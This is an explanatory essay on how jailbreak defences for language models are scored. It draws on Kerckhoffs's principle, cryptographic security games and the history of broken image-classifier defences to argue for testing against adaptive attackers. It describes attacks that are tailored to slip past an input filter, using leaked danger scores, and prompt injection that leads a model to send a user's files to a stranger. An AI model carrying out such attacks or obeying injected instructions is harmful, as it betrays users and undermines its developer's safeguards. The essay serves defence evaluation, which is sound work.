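# Kerckhoffs's principle and adaptive attackers as a standard for scoring jailbreak defences

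## What does Kerckhoffs's principle say, and what is a jailbreak defence score?

Kerckhoffs's principle is a rule for designing and judging ciphers. It requires a system to stay secure even when the enemy knows everything about it except the key, a small secret that its users can replace at will. Auguste Kerckhoffs proposed it as advice to the French army in *La cryptographie militaire* in 1883, and cryptographers still normally assume that an attacker knows this much. A jailbreak is an input that gets an AI model to give help its developer means it to refuse, such as help with making a weapon. A defence is any measure against this, from extra training to a filter in front of the model. Researchers who propose a defence usually publish a score for it, which is the share of harmful requests for which some attack still works.

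A jailbreak defence's score depends on who attacks it. Cryptographers assume an attacker who has studied the cipher and tailors the attack to it. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) complain that most tests of language model defences don't assume such an attacker, and they cite Kerckhoffs for the stricter standard. It is not obvious that this standard applies to chatbots, because every cipher has a key and a chatbot has no obvious equivalent.

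### Six requirements for an army cipher

Kerckhoffs was a Dutch linguist who taught German in Paris. According to *Kerckhoffs’ Principle* (Petitcolas, 2023), cryptographers in his day mainly wanted a secure telegraph system. Kerckhoffs had a low opinion of the ciphers then in use. He tells of a coded dispatch that reached the war ministry during the Russo-Turkish war, while the head of the cipher office was away. The minister asked a staff officer to try to decipher it without the key, and the officer succeeded within a few hours.

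A few people who exchange letters for a short while can get by with many ingenious tricks, Kerckhoffs thought. A method that has to serve all the commanders of an army for an unlimited time is a harder matter, and for that he set six requirements:

1. Nobody can decipher the system in practice, even if mathematics does not rule it out.
2. The system does not depend on secrecy, and its capture does no harm.
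3. Correspondents can pass on and remember the key without written notes, and can change it when they like.
4. The system works over the telegraph.
5. It is portable, and one person can operate it.
6. It is easy to use, without mental strain or a long list of rules.

The second of these, which now bears his name, is that the system must not require secrecy ("n'exige pas le secret") and must be able to fall into enemy hands without trouble ("puisse sans inconvénient tomber entre les mains de l'ennemi"). Kerckhoffs used "secret" to mean the material part of the system, not the key. The material part is the tables, code dictionaries and mechanical devices that a clerk needs to use the system. The French army of 1883 relied on such a dictionary, and he wanted it to stop. He reasoned that if many people carry a copy, every engagement in which any of them fights may give the system away, a risk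 that has little to do with treason. An army that depends on a secret dictionary can therefore hardly let anyone below its commanders-in-chief use it.

Gantmann and Akhawe observe in *(Re)-introducing La Cryptographie Militaire* that Kerckhoffs's first three requirements have lasted, although those were the ones his contemporaries disputed. They also observe that computers have made the last three largely irrelevant, and that people who quote the second requirement often forget the part of the third about replacing the key.

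### Why the key stands apart from the system

That forgotten part explains why the principle lets the key stay secret. Any secret can leak, and it then matters how hard the secret is to replace. An army that loses its code dictionary has to compile and print a new one and carry it to every post before anyone can write safely again, but it can replace a lost key by picking another. In one of Kerckhoffs's examples, the whole key is the word *Champigny*, which sets the order of a cipher alphabet. Petitcolas concludes more generally that the secrets in any security system should be few and easy to replace.

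Kerckhoffs thought a cipher should be strong even if its key could be replaced. Some officers argued that battlefield orders matter for only three or four hours, so a cipher need only hold out that long, and that the army could change keys whenever it liked. He replied that a besieged commander's report to a relieving army stays sensitive for longer, and that an enemy who has solved one message can immediately read every later one in the same key. He wrote that being able to change keys at will was essential, but that nobody should count on managing it throughout a long campaign.

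The mathematician Claude Shannon gave the idea its modern form in *Communication Theory of Secrecy Systems* (1949). He described a cipher as a family of reversible transformations Tᵢ, one for each key i. The sender turns a message M into a cryptogram E = TᵢM, and the receiver, who knows i, reverses the transformation. Shannon assumed that "the enemy knows the system being used", which means the enemy knows every transformation and the probability of each key, but not which key the sender chose. A system with only one key therefore provides no secrecy.

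A large number of keys does not by itself make a cipher safe. A cipher that swaps each letter of the alphabet for another has 26! possible keys (about 4 × 10^26), but Shannon estimated that about thirty letters of enciphered English are usually enough to leave only one sensible solution. The design also has to be good, and the purpose of assuming that the enemy knows the design is to test it.

Shannon expected readers to call the assumption unrealistic, because codebreakers often do not know which cipher they face. He answered that a mathematician can treat this uncertainty as part of the key. If the enemy cannot tell which of three types of cipher the sender used, the choice of type becomes the first part of the key. That choice makes a poor key, however, because it adds very little for an enemy to guess and changing it means rebuilding the system. Shannon also argued that the assumption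 is "pessimistic and hence safe", and realistic in the long run, since a designer must expect the enemy to find the system out eventually.

Kerckhoffs's second requirement allows a designer to keep a cipher private, provided that the cipher would stay secure if it were exposed. People often mistake the principle for a duty to publish. Kerckhoffs did want openness, but he recommended it separately, urging the ministry to accept only a method that military schools could teach in public and that neighbouring countries could copy if they pleased. *Kerckhoffs' Principle*, an article on a Tel Aviv University site, quotes the security researcher Steven Bellovin, who sees nothing wrong with also trying to keep a system secret, so long as nobody relies on the secrecy.

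### Jailbreaks and the measures against them

The attacker in a jailbreak is the user. NIST (2025), the American standards institute, defines a jailbreak as a direct prompting attack intended to get around restrictions on a model's output. In prompt injection, a third party attacks the user by planting instructions in a web page, email or other material that the model processes on the user's behalf. These instructions might make the model send the user's private files to a stranger. Nasr and colleagues distinguish the two by whose intent the attacker works against, which is the model designer's in a jailbreak and the user's in prompt injection.

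*CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (Luo and Han, 2026) departs from this usage by treating jailbreaks as one form of prompt injection. The difference still matters for testing, because a jailbreak test needs a list of things the model should refuse, while a prompt injection test needs an innocent task with a hostile instruction hidden in its materials.

Luo and Han sort defences by where they act on the path from a user's message to the model's answer. In safety training, the developer adjusts the model before anyone uses it so that it tends to refuse harmful requests. A system prompt is a set of standing instructions that the developer places ahead of the user's message. An input filter screens the message and can block it before the model answers. An output filter screens the draft answer and can block it, usually reading it alongside the question, because the same paragraph can be harmless in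 reply to one question and dangerous in reply to another.

Some defences work on the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally while processing text. *Beyond the Prompt* (2026) presents a detector that checks these activations for signs of a jailbreak before the model has produced its answer. Companies can run several defences around one model, and together they make up the model's safeguards.

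### How researchers arrive at a score

To score a defence, a researcher needs a list of harmful requests, at least one attack, and a judge, which is the person or model that decides whether an answer counts as a success for the attacker. The usual result is the attack success rate, or ASR:

ASR = harmful requests for which the attack gets a harmful answer within its budget ÷ harmful requests in the test

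A lower ASR means a better defence, other things being equal. Often they are not, partly because attack budgets differ. The attack budget is the queries, computing, money or expert time the attacker may use. Suppose an attack has a one in ten chance of working on each try, for every request, and the tries are independent. A researcher who averages over all tries reports an ASR of 10%. A researcher who allows twenty tries per request and counts the attack as successful if any of them works reports about 88%, because 1 − 0.9²⁰ ≈ 0.88.

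Luo and Han show the same effect in real models without using a jailbreak. They sent 100 plainly worded harmful requests to several models and counted a request as successful if any try succeeded. Vicuna, an older open model, complied with 58% of the requests within 5 tries, 83% within 15 and 98% within 80. Llama 2, also an older model but with stronger safety training, went only from 4% within 5 tries to 9% within 80. Extra tries therefore raise some scores more than others, so a fixed factor can't correct for a different number of tries.

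The choice of judge can affect the score even more. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, ran eight attacks against three models, with 50 harmful requests for each, and compared several judges. The crudest judge, a keyword matcher, counts any answer without a stock refusal phrase as a success. For attacks that translate the request into a less common language, it counted 144 successes in 150 cases (96.0%). A language model with written criteria, which ask whether the answer is specific and convincing, counted 4 (2.7%). The researchers then checked 50 final answers from Vicuna and found that 31 only translated the request back into English, without refusing it or providing any help.

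Nguyen and colleagues do not call any one judge right throughout, because they had no independent human labels to check against. The judge compared with the keyword matcher was not always the strictest, either. On another attack, it counted 56 successes in 150 cases, while a third judge counted none. An ASR is of little use as a measurement unless it is reported with the judge and budget used.

### One filter under three tests

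Suppose a company runs a chatbot for chemistry students behind an input filter. The filter gives every message a danger score between 0 and 1 and blocks anything above 0.5. A tester has 100 harmful requests and a reliable judge, and can proceed in three ways.

In a static test she uses a fixed list of attack prompts that other people collected last year, when the prompts worked against other models. The company's engineers had trained the filter on many of them. Three requests get through, so the ASR is 3%. Next she tries a generic attack, an algorithm that searches for a successful wording automatically, and runs it exactly as released. Its inventors wrote it for chatbots without a filter, so the search doesn't use the danger score, and the filter blocks most of the wordings it finds before they reach the model. The ASR is 12%. Finally she finds out how the filter works and changes the algorithm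 to look for wordings that both pass the filter and draw an answer from the model. This is an adaptive attack, one that an attacker fits to a particular defence, and its ASR against the same filter is 70%.

Tests also differ in how much of the system the tester can see. With white-box access, she can see the internals of both the filter and the chatbot and calculate how a change of wording would affect them. With black-box access, she sees only what the system returns. Nasr and colleagues divide black-box access by whether the system returns numerical scores along with its answers. A tester who learns that a message scored 0.52 knows that she is close, which she couldn't tell from the word "blocked" alone. NIST adds a gray-box category for attacks with access between white-box and black-box, such as when the attacker knows a model's architecture but not its parameters.

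White-box access and adaptiveness are separate properties of an attack. A tester with full access may still run a generic attack unmodified, while an outsider who learns from each refusal is adapting, even with only black-box access.

So far the tester has sent only harmful requests, which leaves out half of what the company needs to know. She therefore takes 100 legitimate questions from chemistry students and counts how many the filter blocks. That share is the false refusal rate. Then she moves the filter's threshold and repeats both tests, with these invented results:

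| Filter setting | ASR, adaptive attack | False refusal rate |
|---|---|---|
| Blocks scores above 0.9 | 85% | 1% |
| Blocks scores above 0.5 | 70% | 6% |
| Blocks scores above 0.1 | 15% | 60% |
| Blocks everything | 0% | 100% |

The last setting has a perfect ASR, and a chatbot that refuses every message would top any ranking based on ASR alone. Recent papers tend to report both numbers, though under various names. *Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses* (2026) uses "false positive rate" for the share of benign prompts that a defence wrongly blocks, and *TERM* (2026) plots defence success against over-refusal on one chart to show each method's trade-off.

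The choice of legitimate questions needs as much care as the choice of attacks. In *Beyond the Prompt*, the model LLaDA, with no added defence, refused none of the questions from ordinary science, mathematics and programming tests, but refused 12.22% of the prompts in XSTest, a collection of harmless requests that resemble unsafe ones. A company that measured false refusals only on school mathematics could make its filter far too strict without noticing.

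The tester in the example has three attack scores for one filter: 3%, 12% and 70%. A cryptographer would discard the first two because the attacker in those tests did not know the system. Should developers of jailbreak defences do the same? If so, how can anyone compare two defences when each was tested against a different attack designed specifically for it?

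## How does cryptography test a design against an attacker who adapts?

A cryptographer would object to all three scores for the chemistry filter, even the 70% from the adaptive attack. Kerckhoffs's principle covers only what the attacker knows. Modern definitions of secure encryption also cover what the attacker may do and how many attackers the claim applies to. That makes three separate demands:

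- The attacker knows the whole design and lacks only the key.
- The attacker chooses each query after seeing the answers to earlier ones.
- The claim holds for every attacker within a stated budget, including attackers nobody has thought of yet.

A test can meet one of these conditions without meeting the others. An enemy who has captured a cipher machine may know everything about it but still only be able to listen to radio messages. The tester who scored 70% against the filter was one person using one algorithm, and a better attacker might have scored 95%.

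### A guessing game with a hidden coin

Nobody can say whether a cipher is secure without first defining security rigorously, as Sloan observed in *The Notion of Security for Probabilistic Public-key Cryptosystems* (1986). The definition cryptographers now use goes back to Goldwasser and Micali's *Probabilistic Encryption & How To Play Mental Poker* (1982), which requires that an adversary who knows the encryption algorithm and has the ciphertext (the encrypted message) learn nothing about the original text. If an enemy can tell from the ciphertext that a message is more likely an order to attack than to retreat, the cipher has failed, even if the enemy never recovers a word of the message.

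"Any information" is hard to test directly, so cryptographers turn it into a game. Bellare, Desai and colleagues (2000), in *A Concrete Security Treatment of Symmetric Encryption*, describe several versions for ciphers in which sender and receiver share a key. One of them, left-or-right indistinguishability, runs as follows:

1. A referee picks a random key, flips a coin and keeps both hidden.
2. The attacker hands over two messages of equal length, a left one and a right one.
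3. The referee encrypts the left message if the coin came up heads and the right message if it came up tails, and returns the ciphertext.
4. The attacker studies the ciphertext and submits another pair. This continues until she runs out of queries, and the same coin flip applies every time.
5. The attacker says "left" or "right".

The attacker is a program, and its author may have read the cipher's full design before writing the program. The referee draws the key only afterwards. The rules therefore include Kerckhoffs's assumption. They also let the attacker adapt, because each new pair of messages can depend on everything it has seen. The two messages in a pair must have equal length because a ciphertext usually reveals the message's length, and the game does not require a cipher to hide that.

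The test lets the attacker write the messages because a designer can't know what an enemy will already have guessed. For example, an army besieging a town may be sure that the commander's next report will be one of two sentences and want only to know which. If no attacker can tell apart the encryptions of any two messages she chooses, the army can't tell apart the encryptions of those two sentences either.

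The attacker's score is her advantage over guessing:

Advantage = Pr[she says "right" when the referee encrypts the right messages] − Pr[she says "right" when the referee encrypts the left messages]

An attacker who guesses by tossing her own coin says "right" half the time in both cases, so her advantage is 0. An attacker who always says "right" also has an advantage of 0, because she says it every time in both cases. One who says "right" in 60% of the games where that is correct and 40% of the games where it isn't has an advantage of 0.2 and wins 60% of her games. An attacker who is never wrong has an advantage of 1. A cipher is good if every attacker with reasonable resources has an advantage very close to 0.

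### How to beat a cipher that repeats itself

A deterministic cipher always turns the same message into the same ciphertext under a given key. Suppose headquarters uses one to send a single order, either "hold" or "move". If the cipher scrambles well, an eavesdropper who sees only that ciphertext learns nothing from it.

The same cipher always loses this game. The attacker first submits the pair ("hold", "hold"), which gets her the encryption of "hold" whichever way the coin lands. Then she submits ("hold", "move"). If the referee returns the same ciphertext as before, the coin chose left; otherwise it chose right. She can't be mistaken, because different messages must have different ciphertexts under one key for the receiver to be able to decrypt them. Her advantage is 1, and she needs only two queries and one comparison. She learns nothing about the key, and a longer key wouldn't stop her.

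The eavesdropper was harmless only because he could not ask for anything and saw just one message. If he listened for a week, he would notice repeated orders too. In public-key encryption, anyone may encrypt but only the holder of a private key can decrypt. An attacker doesn't even need a referee there because, as Bellare and colleagues note, she can use the public key to make ciphertexts herself.

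The remedy is to encrypt the same message differently each time. This is the "probabilistic encryption" in Goldwasser and Micali's title. The sender's program mixes fresh random bits or a new counter value into each encryption, so two encryptions of "hold" look unrelated.

### What the attacker may ask for

Cryptographers grade attacks by what the attacker can obtain:

| Type of attack | What the attacker obtains |
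|---|---|
| Ciphertext-only | Ciphertexts |
| Known-plaintext | Ciphertexts together with their messages, which she didn't choose |
| Chosen-plaintext | Encryptions of messages she chooses |
| Chosen-ciphertext | Also decryptions of ciphertexts she chooses |

An attack is adaptive if the attacker uses earlier answers to make her later choices. The left-or-right game models an adaptive chosen-plaintext attack. In the chosen-ciphertext version, the referee also decrypts any ciphertext the attacker sends, except those he returned in answer to one of her pairs, because decrypting those would reveal the result of the coin toss.

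Security against one type of attack does not guarantee security against a stronger one. *From Known-Plaintext Security to Chosen-Plaintext Security* (Damgård and Nielsen, 2001) studies modes of operation, which are methods for encrypting a long message with a block cipher that handles only one short block at a time. It proves that CBC, a widely used mode, resists known-plaintext attacks if its block cipher does, but may still be broken by a chosen-plaintext attack.

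A scheme that withstands chosen-plaintext attack can still fail against a chosen-ciphertext attack, in which the attacker can also request decryptions. Bellare and colleagues proved that two common encryption modes, CBC and counter mode, withstand chosen-plaintext attack if the underlying block cipher is good. They also point out that simple chosen-ciphertext attacks defeat both modes.

Counter mode shows why. The sender uses the key and a counter to produce a random-looking string of bits, then flips each bit of the message where that string has a 1. Suppose the attacker submits the pair (0000, 1111) and receives a ciphertext. She flips its last bit and asks the referee to decrypt the result. He has to agree, because it is not the ciphertext he gave her. Flipping a bit of the ciphertext flips the same bit of the message, so she gets back 0001 if he encrypted 0000 and 1110 if he encrypted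 1111. She can always tell which message he encrypted, so her advantage is again 1.

Nobody in real life hands an enemy a decryption machine, however, and for years that made chosen-ciphertext attacks easy to dismiss.

### A million questions to a web server

In 1998, Daniel Bleichenbacher of Bell Laboratories wrote in *Chosen Ciphertext Attacks Against Protocols Based on the RSA Encryption Standard PKCS* that many people considered weakness to a chosen-ciphertext attack merely theoretical, because the attack seemed to require a device that returned complete decryptions. He showed that one bit of information per ciphertext was enough, and that ordinary web servers were revealing that bit.

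He examined SSL 3.0, a protocol that protected web connections. At the start of a connection, the browser chose a random secret, packed it into a standard format that always began with the same two bytes, and encrypted the result with the server's public RSA key. If the server decrypted a message and found the format wrong, it sent an alert and closed the connection. Anyone could therefore send a server an altered ciphertext and learn whether it decrypted to the right format.

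RSA lets an attacker change a ciphertext so that the hidden message is multiplied by a number she chooses, even if she doesn't know the message. When the server accepts such a product, she learns its first two bytes, which confine the product to a narrow range and so limit what the original message can be. She uses those limits to pick her next multiplier, and each further success roughly halves the range of possible messages until only one remains.

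Bleichenbacher's estimates show how much the attacker gains by adapting. For a typical key of 1,024 bits, a random ciphertext has the right format about once in 364,000 tries, on his least favourable assumption. The attacker needs about three correctly formatted ciphertexts to get started, which takes roughly 1.1 million tries. After that, she knows enough about the message to choose multipliers that succeed about once in eleven tries, so the remaining thousand or so halvings take only about 11,000 tries in total. The whole attack takes around 2²⁰, or one million, tries, and Bleichenbacher confirmed by experiment that his algorithm could decrypt a message this way.

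The number of tries an attacker needed also depended on details unrelated to the strength of RSA. If the key's length in bits was one more than a multiple of eight, about 8,000 tries were enough. Servers could also reveal whether a message's format was right in ways their designers had overlooked. Bleichenbacher described a server that checks the format, then a digital signature, and rejects the message in the same way if either is wrong. An attacker can still learn whether the format was right by timing the reply, because the server checks the signature only if the format is right. The SSL documentation didn't clearly specify how servers should respond to errors, and implementations varied.

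A definition of security therefore has to account for everything the attacker can observe, including error messages and delays. The danger score that the chemistry filter might return with each refusal is one such leak. The leak in SSL was hard to fix permanently. According to *Crypto Groundhog Day* (2022), it was finally fixed, "hopefully", in version 1.3 of SSL's successor, TLS, which no longer uses RSA to send the shared secret. That version came out in 2018, twenty years after the attack.

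### No attacker, within limits

The demand that a claim cover every attacker needs a limit, because an attacker with unlimited time can try every key. Bellare and colleagues state the limit in numbers, an approach they call concrete security. In simplified form, a scheme is (t, q, ε)-secure if

Advantage(A) ≤ ε for every attacker A that runs for at most time t and makes at most q queries.

Cryptographers count an attacker's queries separately from her computing time because the two have different limits. She can compute on her own for as long as she can pay for it, but every query needs the victim's cooperation.

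Earlier definitions were asymptotic. They required only that, as keys get longer, any efficient attacker's advantage shrink towards zero faster than the inverse of any fixed power of the key length. This is useful for theory, but an engineer can't use it to choose a key length.

The two ways of measuring can diverge widely, as they did in November 2026, when Anthropic reported a quantum algorithm for attacking module lattices, the mathematical structures behind several new encryption standards. The result was dramatic in asymptotic terms because it showed that enlarging one component of these systems adds much less security against quantum computers than cryptographers had believed. CIRG, a panel of cryptographers who review attacks discovered with AI, then assessed the attack against the standards as they are. Its *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026)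 found that the attack would need far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations, and that older attacks need much less computation, though still far too much to be practical.

A concrete bound can also tell a user when to stop using a key. For CBC, Bellare and colleagues proved in effect that

Advantage ≤ 2ε′ + σ(σ − 1) / 2ˡ

where ε′ is the best advantage anyone can get against the block cipher itself, σ is the number of blocks encrypted under one key, and l is the length of a block in bits. The last term is there because ciphertext blocks eventually start to repeat by chance, and each repetition gives the attacker something to compare, much as with the deterministic cipher.

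DES, the American encryption standard of the time, had 64-bit blocks. After 34 megabytes under one key, the last term is about one in a million. After 34 gigabytes it reaches about 1, and the bound guarantees nothing. With the 128-bit blocks of the newer standard AES, the term is only about 2⁻⁶⁶ after the same 34 gigabytes. Bellare and colleagues found attacks that come close to the bound, so the loss of security is real, not just a weakness of the proof.

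Cryptographers usually use a reduction to prove that a design resists attackers who don't exist yet. They suppose that some attacker, using any method, beats CBC. They then show how to use that attacker to build a program that beats the block cipher with about the same time and number of queries. If no program can beat the block cipher within those limits, then no such attacker on CBC exists.

A concrete security proof gives an upper bound on what any attacker can do, whereas an experiment gives only a lower bound. If a tester gets harmful answers to 70% of her requests, the best possible attack succeeds at least 70% of the time, and testing more attacks can only raise that bound. A published attack success rate is therefore never an upper bound, however good the attack. Whether anyone could prove an upper bound for a jailbreak defence is a separate and harder question.

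### Where the proofs stop

The ceiling for CBC depends on ε′, and nobody has proved a useful limit on ε′ for any practical block cipher. Security proofs for public-key encryption also rest on an unproven assumption, typically that some mathematical problem, such as factoring large numbers, is hard. Cryptography relies on operations that are easy to do and hard to undo, and proving that such operations exist is one of the great open problems in computer science (Schneier, 2026, *Will AI Break Cryptography This Week?*).

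At this point cryptographers rely on experience. They publish a design, invite others to break it and wait. Goldwasser (2026), in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*, argues that confidence should rest on a system's ability to withstand rigorous scrutiny rather than on the absence of attacks. A cipher that nobody has tried to break and one that hundreds of experts have tried and failed to break both have zero known breaks, but only the experts' failure is evidence that a cipher is secure.

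NIST has organised this scrutiny through open competitions. In 1997 it invited proposals for a cipher to replace DES, and in 1998 it published fifteen candidates. The designers had good reason to look for faults in one another's ciphers, and other cryptographers looked for them too. NIST narrowed the field to five, chose a Belgian design called Rijndael in 2000 and made it the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES) in 2001.

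Attackers in such a contest can learn something without breaking a cipher completely. AES with a 128-bit key scrambles each block in ten rounds, and cryptanalysts attack versions with fewer rounds to see how much margin the full cipher has. In July 2026, researchers using an Anthropic model, Claude Mythos Preview, made an attack on seven rounds 200 to 800 times faster. SC Media's *AI model discovers cryptographic weaknesses in HAWK and AES* (2026) reports that the attack still needs an impractical number of chosen plaintexts and that nobody has to change any software. Recording the number of rounds attacked and the resources required captures progress that a score of "unbroken" would have hidden.

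In 2016 NIST began a second contest, for public-key systems that could resist attacks by quantum computers. One entry, SIKE, grew out of SIDH, a method David Jao and Luca De Feo had published in 2011. The best general attack then known needed about p^(1/4) steps, where p is a large prime number in the design. For SIKE's smallest proposed version, which used a 434-bit prime, that is more than 2¹⁰⁸ steps. SIKE advanced to the contest's fourth round on 5 July 2022.

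By the end of that month, Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru of KU Leuven had broken SIKE. *Key recovery attack on SIDH* (Doge Protocol, 2022), a message posted on NIST's public forum on 30 July, reported that their program recovered a key for the smallest version in about 62 minutes on a single processor core. *Castryck-Decru attack on SIKE SIDH* (Sutherland, 2022) gave times of about 2, 8 and 20 hours for the larger versions. Castryck and Decru had published their code, so other researchers could check the claim within days. SIKE's designers accepted that it was insecure and advised people not to use it.

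SIKE shows the limits of security proofs as well as of track records. *An Efficient Key Recovery Attack on SIDH* (Castryck and Decru, 2023) lists earlier results against SIDH, including a chosen-ciphertext attack that worked when someone reused a key. SIKE's designers had fixed this and could prove that their fix resisted adaptive attackers, assuming the underlying SIDH problem was hard. Castryck and Decru then solved the SIDH problem itself, using only public information and no queries. The proof remained correct, but it no longer protected anyone because its assumption was false.

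SIDH had survived for eleven years, but the length of time a system survives is weak evidence of its security unless we also know how much skilled effort went into trying to break it. On this basis, Schneier judges the newer lattice-based public-key systems to be easier targets than RSA, because mathematicians have studied factoring for much longer.

AI is now changing how much cryptanalysis can be done in a year. HAWK, a digital signature scheme in NIST's process, had withstood two years of expert review when Claude Mythos Preview found a hidden symmetry in its mathematics. Birch (2026) reports in *AI and Crypto, Friends and Foes* that the model worked largely on its own for about 60 hours and cost around $100,000. Its attack cut the work needed to recover a key for the smallest test version from about 2⁶⁴ operations to 2³⁸. HAWK's designers confirmed the finding and withdrew the scheme.

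Failed attacks are informative only if people know how hard the attackers tried. Anthropic told CIRG that it had found no better attack on systems built from unstructured lattices, and CIRG counts this as meaningful evidence in favour of those systems. CIRG also asks AI companies to report which systems resisted attack, what the companies tried and how much effort they spent on each.

### Strength as a price

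Even an unbroken system gets weaker as attacks get easier. RSA is the clearest case because its strength depends on how hard it is to factor a large number into two primes, and people have measured that difficulty for decades by factoring public challenge numbers. The record had stood at 829 bits since 2020. On 3 September 2026, Eric Lu announced that he had factored an 862-bit number. *New RSA number factored* estimates that a key of that size is about as strong as a 74-bit key for an ordinary cipher, which an attacker could find by trying at most 2⁷⁴ possibilities.

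The factoring record was broken again sixteen days later, according to *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (Ivezic, 2026). Stephen Weis, a researcher at Anthropic, used Claude and idle graphics processors (GPUs) to factor RSA-896, an 896-bit challenge number. *Can AI Crack RSA Encryption?* (Eisele, 2026) reports that this took ten days and about 30 GPU-years, or roughly 1,100 GPUs running at once. Claude adapted existing factoring software to run on GPUs.

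These records came from better engineering of a known attack, not from a new weakness in RSA. The resources needed for the attack continue to fall. *Google DeepMind's AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that in November, AI agents at Google DeepMind found two ways to attack 1,024-bit keys with fewer resources. Some older systems still use keys of that length.

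RSA keys today are usually 2,048 bits long. The monitoring site *Is RSA broken?* (2026) estimated on 1 December that factoring such a key would be about 35 billion times as hard as factoring RSA-896. At the efficiency Weis achieved, it would take roughly a trillion GPU-years. Cryptographers choose key lengths with this much margin because they expect attacks to improve. The claim that "RSA is secure" is therefore incomplete without the key length, the attacker's budget and the date.

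The estimate also assumes that the attacker uses the best published method. Four days after the estimate appeared, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced in a joint statement that each company's researchers had discovered mathematical weaknesses in some of the internet's cryptography. NIST's post-quantum standards don't share these weaknesses. The companies reported the weaknesses to the US government and said they posed no immediate threat to the public. They didn't disclose the methods or the affected systems, so outsiders know that some published estimates of cryptographic strength are too high, but not which ones or by how much.

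## How are jailbreak defences scored now, and why are most of the attacks not adaptive?

Researchers who propose a jailbreak defence usually run the attacks on it themselves, before publication, whereas cryptographers rely on a new cipher only after hostile experts have spent years trying to break it. Researchers once tested defences for image classifiers in the same way as jailbreak defences, and later attacks overturned many of the published results.

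### What happened to the defences of image classifiers

An image classifier is a program that labels pictures, for instance as a truck or a cat. An adversarial example is a picture that someone has altered very slightly to make the classifier mislabel it. Attackers usually find the alteration by following the classifier's gradient, which shows how a small change to each pixel would affect the answer. They change every pixel a little in the direction that makes a wrong label more likely, recalculate the gradient and repeat.

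Some researchers built detectors to recognise such pictures and reject them. Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, tested ten detectors from seven papers against attackers with three levels of knowledge. A zero-knowledge attacker is unaware of the detector. A limited-knowledge attacker knows how it was built and trained but cannot see the finished detector, and a perfect-knowledge attacker sees everything. Six of the ten were much weaker than their authors believed, even against a zero-knowledge attacker. Carlini and Wagner then wrote a perfect-knowledge attack for each detector and evaded all ten. Five detectors added no protection, three added a little, and two helped only on simple images.

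One of the ten defences was a handwritten-digit classifier trained to put altered pictures in a separate class. It caught 98.5% of the altered pictures that Carlini and Wagner made without taking the defence into account. When they ran the same algorithm on the defended classifier, the attack succeeded every time, with alterations only about 10% larger.

A year later, *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defences from the ICLR 2018 conference, all of which were claimed to withstand white-box attack. Seven of them worked by spoiling the gradient, so that an attacker who followed it got stuck although successful alterations still existed. Athalye and his co-authors found ways round this and broke six of the seven completely and the seventh partly. One of the six resized and padded each picture at random. The paper that proposed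 this defence had considered an attack that took many random choices into account at once, but dismissed it as computationally impossible. Athalye and his co-authors carried it out, and the classifier's accuracy fell to zero from 32.8%, the lowest figure in the original paper. The two defences that lived up to their claims both trained the classifier on adversarial examples, and their accuracy under attack was still only 47% and 15%.

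According to *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020), the share of image defences tested with adaptive attacks rose from almost none in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. Tramèr and colleagues picked thirteen recent defences from leading conferences and broke them all, in most cases until the defended classifier did no better than an ordinary one. Almost all of the thirteen papers had reported adaptive attacks of their own, but often they had reused an attack adapted to an earlier defence without considering what the new one required. Tramèr and colleagues needed no new techniques, and their attacks were simpler than those in the original papers. However, no single attack would have broken all thirteen defences, and they concluded that adaptive attacks cannot be automated.

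Between those two studies, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) set out how to test a defence in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*. They told authors to state a threat model, to assume, as Kerckhoffs did, that the attacker knows how the defence works, and then to look for any attack that might defeat it. They wrote that a defence must resist non-adaptive attacks, but that a test that stops there is "of very limited utility".

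Much of their advice concerns attacks that fail for the wrong reason. A failed attack may mean that the defence is good or that the attack has a bug, and the two look alike in a table of results. Carlini and colleagues therefore proposed checks on the attack itself:

- Allowing larger alterations should raise the success rate, and with no limit on alterations the attack should always succeed.
- Doubling the number of search steps should make no difference. If it does, the search stopped too early.
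- A white-box attack should do at least as well as a black-box one, because the attacker can do everything a black-box attacker can.
- The attack should defeat a model that the tester has broken on purpose.

They also warned that a useless defence could pass every check on their list. They asked authors to publish their code, noting that rebuilding the defences in the 2018 study had taken five times as long as attacking them.

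### Fixed prompts and shared benchmarks

Nasr and colleagues argue that these lessons were lost when researchers moved on to language models. Researchers now test defences either with a fixed set of prompts that once worked against other models or with a generic attack that uses little compute. Nasr and colleagues consider testing worse now than it was for image classifiers a decade ago.

*Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses*, published in November 2026, tested four simple defences on two models with a fixed set of 20 prompts, ten that disguise the request and ten that ask the model to play a role. Its threat model allows the attacker to watch the model's answers and try again, but the experiment ran each prompt only once, with no revision after a refusal. One of the defences was a blacklist of nine text patterns typical of role-play, disguised requests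 and attempts to override instructions. An attacker who had read the list would avoid those patterns. The best result came from a standing reminder to refuse harmful requests, which cut successful attacks on one model from 10 to 2 out of 20.

Larger shared benchmarks address the separate problem that every paper used to test in its own way. In *HarmBench*, Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024) counted at least nine incompatible set-ups in earlier work on automated attacks. They found that the maximum answer length alone could change the ASR by up to 30%, so they fixed it at 512 tokens (words or pieces of words). Their benchmark has 510 harmful requests, some with images, and they ran 18 attack methods against 33 models and defences. Attackers and defenders may tune their methods on 100 of the requests but not on the other 410.

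HarmBench measures the attack success rate (ASR) of a given attack method on a given model. Its ban on tuning stops researchers from fitting an attack to the test questions. They can still fit an attack to a particular defence, but running the same 18 methods on every model does not do this.

Chao, Debenedetti and colleagues (2024) standardised the requests, the judge and five defences in *JailbreakBench*, but left the attacks open because they expected a proper attack to differ from one defence to the next. Anyone may submit an attack, including one tailored to a single defence, and the benchmark keeps the successful prompts so that others can check them. It also includes 100 harmless requests, each on the same topic as one of its 100 harmful ones, to expose defences that refuse too much. JailbreakBench has models write 150 tokens by default, so its scores are not comparable with HarmBench's,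 even for the same attack.

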